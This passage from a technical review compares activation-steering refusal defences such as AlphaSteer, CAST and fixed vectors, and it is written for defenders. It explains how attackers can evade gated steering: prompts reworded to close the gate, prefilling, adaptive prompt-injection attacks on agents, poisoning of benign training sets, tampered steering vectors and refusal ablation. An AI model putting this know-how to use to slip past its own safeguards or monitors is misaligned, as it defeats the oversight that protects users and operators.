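AlphaSteer's results on the two tests rank the models in opposite order. It preserved about 95% of benign neighbours on Mistral and Gemma but lost 10 points on MMLU. On Llama, it preserved 74% of benign neighbours and lost only 2.5 points on MMLU.

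The form of the gate may explain this. CAST's detector doesn't trigger on an exam question that looks nothing like a harmful request, so the model answers as usual. AlphaSteer's gate has no threshold, so nearly every prompt gets a small push. That push could change which answer the model picks without making it refuse, and PatchBench would count the wrong answer as preserved. Repeating the test with a rectified gate would show whether small pushes are the cause.

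### A check on a larger model

Canesse and colleagues repeated the neighbour test on Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion parameters.

| Method | Harmful correction | Benign preservation |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 18.0% | 98.6% |
| Fixed vector | 62.5% | 94.5% |
| CAST | 44.6% | 94.6% |
| AdaSteer | 73.6% | 84.2% |
| AlphaSteer | 79.7% | 74.8% |

Here the fixed vector did far less benign damage than either map, but it also corrected less. It gained 44.5 points of correction with 4.1 points of benign damage. AlphaSteer gained another 17 points of correction and did another 20 points of damage. A stronger fixed vector might have done better or worse than AlphaSteer at 80% correction, and finding out would require testing the vector at a range of strengths.

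CAST's detector was useless on this model. It saved a tenth of a point of over-refusal and gave up 18 points of correction.

Canesse and colleagues reasonably read the Scout results as the same trade-off between correction and preservation that they saw in the smaller models. But the results also show that a fixed vector doesn't always make a model refuse half of the benign prompts near a harmful one, since Scout refused about one in twenty.

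### Where the studies conflict

Sheng and colleagues found almost no loss of utility from AlphaSteer. They averaged scores on XSTest, two mathematics tests and AlpacaEval, which compares replies with the unsteered model's. With AlphaSteer, this average changed by +0.2 points on Llama 3.1 8B, −1.7 on Qwen2.5 7B and −1.4 on Gemma 2 9B. They also found that CAST scored zero on mathematics, although CAST did little harm to MMLU scores in PatchBench. Lowet and Kurzeja write that methods like AlphaSteer did not consistently improve on their fixed vector, but they give no figures.

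There are four obvious explanations: the benchmark, the strength of the fixed vector, the size of the model and the training data.

#### The benchmark

The evidence is strongest for the effect of the benchmark, because PatchBench changes the benchmark and holds everything else constant. The same steered Llama model looks nearly undamaged on MMLU but badly damaged on benign neighbours.

Differences in the benign prompts probably account for much of the disagreement about AlphaSteer. In Sheng and colleagues' test, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 91.2% of XSTest prompts when steered with AlphaSteer and 92.4% when unsteered. In PatchBench, the same model answered 73.8% of the benign neighbours with AlphaSteer and 97.1% without it. XSTest prompts contain general alarming wording, while each PatchBench neighbour imitates a particular request that the model had already failed to refuse. Sheng and colleagues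 did not test on MMLU, so their results do not contradict the losses there.

The benchmark is less informative about CAST. When Sheng and colleagues added their refusal vector to every prompt on Llama without a gate, the model still solved 65% of the GSM8K problems, but with CAST it solved 0%. If CAST's steering had a similar effect to the ungated vector, it should have done no worse, even if its detector wrongly fired on every problem. Either CAST's steering was more destructive, or something else in its setup failed.

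Canesse and colleagues tested CAST under better conditions. They chose its layer and threshold using validation prompts that included benign neighbours, which are hard cases for the detector.

The TERM study gives a further reason to distrust baseline scores. Dang and colleagues tested CAST on the same three models as Sheng and colleagues, against seven kinds of attack, six of which were also the same. In Sheng and colleagues' tests, CAST raised the average defence success rate from 21% to 67% on Qwen and from 25% to 73% on Gemma. In Dang and colleagues' tests, it raised the rate only from 41% to 42% on Qwen and from 30% to 34% on Gemma. The *Surgical* vector scored about 80% on Qwen and 42% on Gemma in Sheng and colleagues' tests, but 40% on Qwen and 79% on Gemma in Dang and colleagues' tests.

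Some of this difference existed before any steering. AIM, one of the attacks both studies used, asks the model to play an amoral character. Without a defense, Qwen2.5 7B resisted it 25% of the time in one study and 92% in the other. The attack prompts or generation settings must have differed, so a score from one paper can't serve as the baseline for a method in another.

In the TERM paper's own tests, TERM had the best average defence and the lowest over-refusal on all three models. AdaSteer had the second-best average defence on each, at 91.9%, 91.7% and 85.9%. The range of these figures matches the range in the original AdaSteer paper to the decimal place, so they may be copied and are weak evidence that AdaSteer's results replicate.

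#### The strength of the fixed vector

Both studies that favour AlphaSteer probably applied the fixed vector too strongly. Sheng and colleagues report their main results for it at a strength where the models resisted 99% to 100% of attacks. At that strength, Llama complied with only 4% of the harmless XSTest prompts. With AlphaSteer, Llama resisted 92% of attacks, so the two methods were not compared at equal levels of defence.

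Canesse and colleagues describe their tuning in two ways. In general, they say they chose the settings with the best average of harmful prompts refused and benign prompts accepted. For the fixed vector, they say they maximised refusals while keeping the replies readable. The second account fits the results better. On Gemma, the fixed vector's correction and preservation average 57.8%, compared with 58.5% for the unsteered model. A search that gave benign prompts equal weight would have been unlikely to choose the strength used for that vector.

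Lowet and Kurzeja's vector lowered MMLU scores by half a point, while the one in PatchBench lowered them by 6 to 22 points. PatchBench added its vector at half of the layers, and Lowet and Kurzeja added theirs at only one. They also varied the strength, λ, and found a steady trade-off between defence against attacks and compliance with benign requests as it rose. Strength therefore matters, but how much it contributed to the gap between the studies is unknown, because the vectors, layers and models also differed.

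Excess strength can't be the whole explanation, however. Sheng and colleagues also tested Jailbreak Antidote, a fixed vector with most of its coordinates set to zero, at a more moderate strength. On Llama it stopped 77% of attacks and lowered the average utility score by only 3 points, compared with 38 for the full-strength refusal vector. This suggests that a weaker vector does much less harm. But on Qwen and Gemma it stopped fewer than half of the attacks and still lowered the score by 10 to 14 points. AlphaSteer stopped over 97% of attacks on those two models and lowered the score by less than 2 points.

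Sheng and colleagues also varied the steering strength and reported that the baselines kept their utility only at low strengths. Their comparison exaggerates AlphaSteer's advantage on Llama, but the results on Qwen and Gemma are hard to explain without some benefit from the gate, unless the baselines were badly tuned on those two models.

#### Model size

PatchBench's results are evidence against the idea that maps work only on models above some size, which would explain Lowet and Kurzeja's disappointing result on 4 billion parameters. AlphaSteer preserved 94% to 96% of benign neighbours on the models with 3, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and about 74% on those with 8 and 109 billion. The MMLU losses did not consistently rise or fall with model size.

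This doesn't show that larger models fare worse, since the models also come from different developers. Testing several sizes from one family would separate the effect of size from that of developer. Dang and colleagues did this for TERM on six Qwen3 models and found that the benefit varied irregularly with size. Average defence rose from 45% to 87% at 1.7 billion parameters but only from 67% to 68% at 8 billion. These studies include no comparable series for a learned steering map.

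#### Training data

The evidence can't isolate the effect of training data. Canesse and colleagues trained AlphaSteer without the mathematics problems in Sheng and colleagues' benign set. That omission alone is unlikely to be the cause, because Sheng and colleagues lost little when they left those problems out.

A less obvious difference is that Canesse and colleagues recorded prompts without the template tokens that open the model's reply. The map therefore never trained on those tokens, although it acts on them when the model runs. If benign activations look different at those positions, the null-space constraint does not directly protect them.

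Anyone repeating the experiment will find that PatchBench lists negative strengths for AlphaSteer. Under the paper's formula, a negative strength would push harmful prompts away from refusal. The models refused more, so the code presumably uses the opposite sign.

The harmful data may explain Lowet and Kurzeja's result, because AlphaSteer can steer unfamiliar attacks only weakly, while a fixed vector steers every prompt. PatchBench favours the map because its harmful training and test prompts come from the same collection. Lowet and Kurzeja tested on jailbreaks that none of their methods had trained on, and the first vectors they trained on jailbreaks also transferred poorly. AlphaSteer's weak results on unseen attack families in Chen and colleagues' test fit this explanation, but nobody can check it without figures from Lowet and Kurzeja.

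#### An experiment that would settle more

An experiment could test the effect of the training data directly by fitting AlphaSteer to Llama 3.1 8B twice, once with each study's training prompts, and running both maps on the same PatchBench neighbours and MMLU questions. If the map fitted on Sheng and colleagues' data preserved about 90% of the neighbours instead of 74%, the training data would be the main cause of the difference.

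A second experiment would measure how much the gate contributes. AlphaSteer always pushes along r, so its baseline should be the same r, at the same layers, with the gate fixed at 1 for every prompt. Sheng and colleagues ran that baseline, but their headline results use a strength at which the model refused nearly everything. Canesse and colleagues used a different vector for their baseline. The experiment would run r with and without the gate over a full range of strengths, which would take no new training. The difference in benign damage at equal defence would be the gate's contribution.

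## What a learned map adds for an attacker to exploit

Unlike a fixed vector, a steering map has a gate, a benign training set and, in some forms, millions of stored numbers. How much these help an attacker depends on what the attacker can access.

| The attacker can | Weakness of a map | Weakness of a fixed vector |
|---|---|---|
| Only write prompts | The gate can mistake a harmful prompt for a benign one | An attack works if it starts far enough from refusal |
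| Change the defence or its training data | A change can affect chosen prompts and spare the rest | A change affects every prompt |
| Run and edit the model's weights | Deleting the map switches it off | Deleting the vector switches it off |

### Attackers who only write prompts

The two-number model shows both weaknesses in the first row. The refusal direction is r = (4, 0), the model refuses when the first number exceeds 4, and the map is s(h) = r × (second number − 1)/5. At λ = 1, three versions of a harmful request fare as follows:

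| Harmful request | h | With the map | With the fixed vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original jailbreak | (2, 6) | (6, 6), refused | (6, 6), refused |
| Reworded to look benign to the gate | (2, 1) | (2, 1), answered | (6, 1), refused |
| Reworded to start further from refusal | (−1, 8) | (4.6, 8), refused | (3, 8), answered |

The map doesn't steer the second version, so raising λ doesn't help. The third gets past the fixed vector only when λ is at most 1.25. An operator using a fixed vector can always raise λ, but this increases over-refusal.

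Real attacks use both routes. AlphaSteer pushes prompts from unfamiliar attack families only weakly toward refusal, and a negative gate value pushes a jailbreak away from refusal. A fixed vector has no gate for an attacker to manipulate, but AdaSteer's measurements on Llama 3.1 8B found that most jailbreaks were further from refusal than benign prompts before steering.

### Whether a gate can rely on one activation

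Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, gives a general argument against gates that compare one activation with a benign reference, such as a direction or a null space. For a map of the form s(h) = g(h) r, it goes like this:

1. The gate g(h) is zero whenever h falls in some benign region.
2. If a harmful prompt's activation falls in that region, then s(h) = 0 and h + λs(h) = h at every strength.
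3. The model therefore responds as it would without steering. If it would have given a harmful answer, it still does.
4. Checking the gate again at each generated token changes nothing while the new activations stay in the region.

This is nearly true by definition, because any filter that lets through everything in some region also lets through any harmful prompt there, whether the filter reads one layer or ten. The argument shows that a gate has a blind region, but not how easily an attacker can reach it.

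An attacker can control activations only through the prompt, which must both close the gate and get a harmful answer. These aims partly conflict, because the model has to represent a request to answer it. The conflict is weakest when the gate reads only the last prompt token at one layer. That activation may contain little sign of the request, since later layers can still retrieve it from earlier tokens.

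AlphaSteer's blind region is also larger than the term "null space" suggests. h lies entirely within the protected directions only if thousands of components outside them are zero. But AlphaSteer's push is (w·h) r, so it vanishes whenever the single number w·h is zero.

Mitra's evidence that real attacks reach the blind region came from prefilling, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply. In November 2026, Mitra wrote in a note added to the paper that errors in the evaluation code leave its empirical results unsupported, including those on prefilling. Mitra also wrote that the argument doesn't depend on the experiments. That is true of the four steps above, but the proof sketch also uses the prefilling result to show that an attack can land in the region, and that part no longer has support.

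The paper also counts a second failure as blindness, in which the gate responds but the push is badly aimed. The four steps don't establish this separate problem. In AlphaSteer, the push could only be wrong in size or sign.

### Testing against attackers who know the defence

The way to find out how easily attackers can get past a defence is to let them study it first. Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, did this for a defence against indirect prompt injection, where a web page or email that an AI agent retrieves contains instructions to the agent. CounterSteer has no learned gate. It applies one fixed edit to every token of retrieved text while the model reads it:

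h → ‖h‖ × (h − ασd) / ‖h − ασd‖

Here d is a direction of length one associated with following injected instructions, σ is the spread of the training activations along d, and α is the strength. The rescaling keeps the activation's length unchanged.

CounterSteer chooses which tokens to edit based on where the text came from, which an attacker can't change by rewording it. A refusal defence can't use the source to tell harmful requests from benign ones, because both arrive in the user's turn.

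Russinovich assumed that attackers know the model's weights, the method, the layers and even the exact vector. The results below are for the model gpt-oss-20b. "Hijacking a tool" means making the agent call a tool the attacker chose, and "changing an argument" means putting the attacker's content into a legitimate call.

| Attack | Success without defence | Success against CounterSteer |
|---|---|---|
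| 24 wordings per case, hijacking a tool | Not measured | 3 of 18 cases |
| 24 wordings per case, changing an argument | 18 of 18 cases | 13 of 18 cases |
| Text optimised against a rebuilt copy of the vector | 5 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Text optimised against the exact vector | 22 of 52 | 2 of 52 |
| Six rounds of rewriting against the live agent | 67.3% | 17.5% |
| Replay of texts that had beaten other models | 128 of 2,052 | 0 of 2,052 |

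People wrote the texts in the last row to beat other systems, so the perfect result there doesn't show that the defence would stop attacks designed against it. The second row shows the main weakness. The most successful wordings included bland corrections to an argument, whereas Russinovich had fitted the vector to injections that claimed authority. An ungated vector can therefore also miss attacks that depend little on the direction it suppresses.

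Several details of the testing apply equally to steering maps:

- **Attack the mechanism.** CounterSteer's edit has less effect on a longer activation. Cutting the effective strength by a factor of 1.25 would have raised the success of one attack from 9.6% to 59.6%, but the best text that Russinovich found lengthened the relevant activations by only 0.6%.
- **Check that a failed attack could have worked.** One optimised attack tried to make the model call a tool immediately. In all 306 real compromises of that kind, the model reasoned first, so Russinovich did not count the attack's failure as evidence of robustness.
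- **Choose the final version on one set of attacks and test it on another.** A rival version halved one attack's success during development, from 12.6% to 6.3%. On 24 held-out cases, the attack succeeded 16.7% of the time against the rival and 4.2% against the original.

The tests left gaps. Russinovich did not try text optimised to have a small component along d, or more than six rounds of rewriting.

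The equivalent test for a steering map would give the attacker the gate, r and λ, and measure how often a search finds prompts that close the gate and still get a harmful answer. Testers should run the same search on the fixed vector, with the same number of attempts.

Russinovich's closest comparison with a gated defence is with AGRI, which adds a warning to the model's reasoning when a probe detects an injection. Under six rounds of rewriting, attacks on gpt-oss-20b succeeded 14.3% of the time against AGRI and 17.5% against CounterSteer. On Qwen3 30B, the figures were 41.1% and 18.8%. AGRI's probe often fired and the model followed the injection anyway, so these results don't show that attackers evaded the gate. Russinovich reports that AlphaSteer performed worse than the fixed vector in a pilot, but gives no figures.

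Steering without a gate can lower a model's accuracy on ordinary tasks. When Russinovich put MMLU questions inside retrieved text, CounterSteer lowered gpt-oss-20b's score from 81.0% to 70.2%. The model's GSM8K score stayed at 91.2%.

### Refusal lost through unrelated steering

An operator who steers the same model for another purpose can accidentally make attacks easier. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* tested this on six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, using vectors for traits such as openness and self-awareness. Depending on the trait and the attack, the attack success rate rose by up to 57 percentage points or fell by up to 50. For example, steering Qwen2.5 14B towards self-awareness raised the rate from 4% to 42% without a jailbreak, and a simple jailbreak template raised it to 80%.

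The angle between each vector and the refusal direction largely predicted its effect on attack success. For attacks that dictate the reply's opening sentence, the angle explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors in five of the six models, but almost none in the smallest. Vectors that pointed away from the refusal direction weakened refusal. But removing each vector's component along that direction shrank the change in attack success by only about 15% to 25% in the five larger models. The rest of the vector may affect other directions involved in refusal, or later layers may recreate the component.

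Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, therefore learned which direction to remove. Their method is also called CAST, but it has nothing to do with conditional activation steering. For a steering vector v, it trains a direction q of length one and subtracts the component of v along q:

v → v − (q·v) q

Training makes refusal words at least as likely on harmful prompts as they are in the unsteered model, under two constraints. The model's output on prompts about the trait must stay close to what the original vector produces, and refusal words must not become more likely on benign prompts. Each constraint has a weight that grows while the vector violates it and shrinks once the vector complies.

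Li and Kasneci tested vectors for three traits (corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness) on harmful prompts alone and under six jailbreaks. The average attack success rates were:

| Steering | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vectors | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

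The repair also worked on the GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR attacks, which were not in the training data. Across all the attacks and strengths tested, the repaired vectors never raised average attack success by more than 4.6 points over the unsteered model. They kept 88% of the intended effect on Qwen2.5 14B and slightly strengthened it on the other two models. The main drawback was that Llama's refusal rate on XSTest was up to 4.2 points higher than with the original vectors.

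Both constraints were necessary. For the corrigibility vector on Llama, training without them eliminated the rise in attack success but increased false refusals by 50 points. Removing two directions instead of one from the power-seeking vector on Qwen2.5 7B lowered attack success a little further but more than halved the steering effect.

Neither study ran a refusal map alongside the other vector, but the arithmetic suggests an extra risk. Adding v before a linear gate changes its reading to

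w·(h + v) = w·h + w·v

so v raises or lowers the gate's reading by the same amount for every prompt. In the two-number model, suppose a vector for writing style is (0, −3). It is perpendicular to r, so it doesn't affect refusal directly. But it moves the jailbreak from (2, 6) to (2, 3), which cuts the map's push to 0.4r, and at λ = 1 the activation ends up at (3.6, 3) and the model answers. With fixed steering it ends up at (6, 3) and the model refuses. Anyone who combines a map with other steering therefore needs to check w·v as well as r·v, and to refit the gate with the other vector switched on if w·v is large.

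### Attackers who can change the map or its data

An attacker can also cause the same loss of refusal deliberately. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi et al., 2026) showed that tampering with a shared steering dataset can produce a vector that weakens refusal while still having its advertised effect.

A learned map can make such an attacker's changes harder to detect. If the attacker changes a fixed vector, the effects may show up in tests on quite different prompts. But a changed gate in a map can behave normally on nearly every prompt and fail on one narrow group, which a general benchmark is unlikely to include.

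The benign training set is the most sensitive part. If harmful prompts get into it, by mistake or on purpose, a map fitted by null-space regression learns not to steer similar requests toward refusal. A fixed refusal vector also depends on its training prompts, but it can't exempt a particular topic because it is the same for every input.

### Attackers who hold the weights

Someone who runs their own copy of the model can remove a map or a fixed vector by deleting the code that applies it. They can also attack the model's own refusals. *Efficient Refusal Ablation in LLM through Optimal Transport* (Nanfack, Belilovsky and Dohmatob, 2026) used transport maps to remove refusal from open-weight models. Activation steering is therefore a defence only where the operator controls the computer that runs the model.

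An attacker who has the weights can also rehearse on a private copy before attacking someone else's deployment of the same model. Keeping the steering vector secret gives little protection. When Russinovich simulated an attacker who followed the published recipe, the rebuilt vector had a cosine similarity of about 0.975 with the real one, but the simulated attacker used the same training samples. A vector fitted on 50% more samples had a similarity of 0.88 to 0.91, and Russinovich did not test attacks built on it.

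A private training set might make a map's gate harder to copy than a fixed vector, since the gate depends on the benign prompts as well as the harmful ones. These studies don't test that, so a defender should assume the attacker has the gate.

### Checks for a defender

#### Control of the training data

A defender should record where every prompt came from and limit who can change the harmful and benign sets. The benign set determines what the map leaves unsteered, so it needs at least as careful a review as the harmful set. Running a harmfulness classifier on the benign set and reading the prompts it flags would catch obvious errors.

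Aidakhmetov and colleagues point out that recomputing a published vector from its published texts confirms the calculation but doesn't reveal whether someone has altered the texts. It is safer to compute r from one's own prompts and compare it with the published vector.

Removing the refusal component from a third-party vector is a useful precaution when the vector is meant for some other purpose. Doing so reversed about 82% of the increase in attack success caused by tampering, compared with 15% to 25% of the increase caused by ordinary trait vectors. Deliberate tampering may be concentrated along the refusal direction, while accidental interference is spread over several directions. This repair can't be used on a refusal vector, because it would remove the component that controls refusal.

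#### Integrity of the stored map

The operator can store a cryptographic hash of the map, its layers, its thresholds and λ, and check it whenever the model starts. The hash should include λ because reversing its sign would make the map steer the model away from refusal. A matching hash shows only that the files haven't changed since the operator approved them.

With AlphaSteer, a defender can also check the rank of the stored matrix. AlphaSteer's regression produces matrices of rank at most one, so if the rank is higher, beyond rounding error, the regression did not produce that matrix. Storing only the vectors w and r instead of the full matrix leaves far fewer numbers to inspect.

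The operator can also keep a private set of benign and harmful prompts and record the gate's value on each. Rerunning the prompts after any change to the model, chat template, numerical precision or other steering vectors would reveal a shift in the gate even when the map's files are unchanged.

#### Monitoring the reply

An attack prompt can look benign to the gate, but the attack succeeds only if the model's reply is harmful, so checking the reply can catch some attacks that the gate misses. Mitra recommends reading the model's activations after it starts to reply and stopping the reply if they look harmful. The correction to the paper invalidates the reported performance of Mitra's detector, but not this reasoning.

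Russinovich's work on injected instructions gives independent evidence that the reply can contain a signal that the prompt lacks. It used linear probes to predict whether the model would put the attacker's content into a tool call. On the prompt, the probes scored 0.45 to 0.53, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. While the model was writing the tool call's argument, they scored 0.82 to 0.90. Steering at that point made no detectable difference, with 4 of 65 attacks succeeding compared with 5 without steering. So a monitor that detects trouble in the reply should stop the reply or block the tool call rather than steer further.

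A separate classifier that reads the finished text doesn't depend on the steered model's activations. It can still miss harmful content, for example in code or an unusual language, and the operator has to hold back the text until the check finishes. For a reasoning model, the check should include the reasoning if users can see it.

Logging the gate's value with each reply the monitor flags helps identify what failed. If the reply is harmful and the gate was nearly closed, the gate misclassified the prompt and needs similar examples in its harmful training set. If the gate was open, the push was too weak or the model counteracted it, and retraining the gate would not help.
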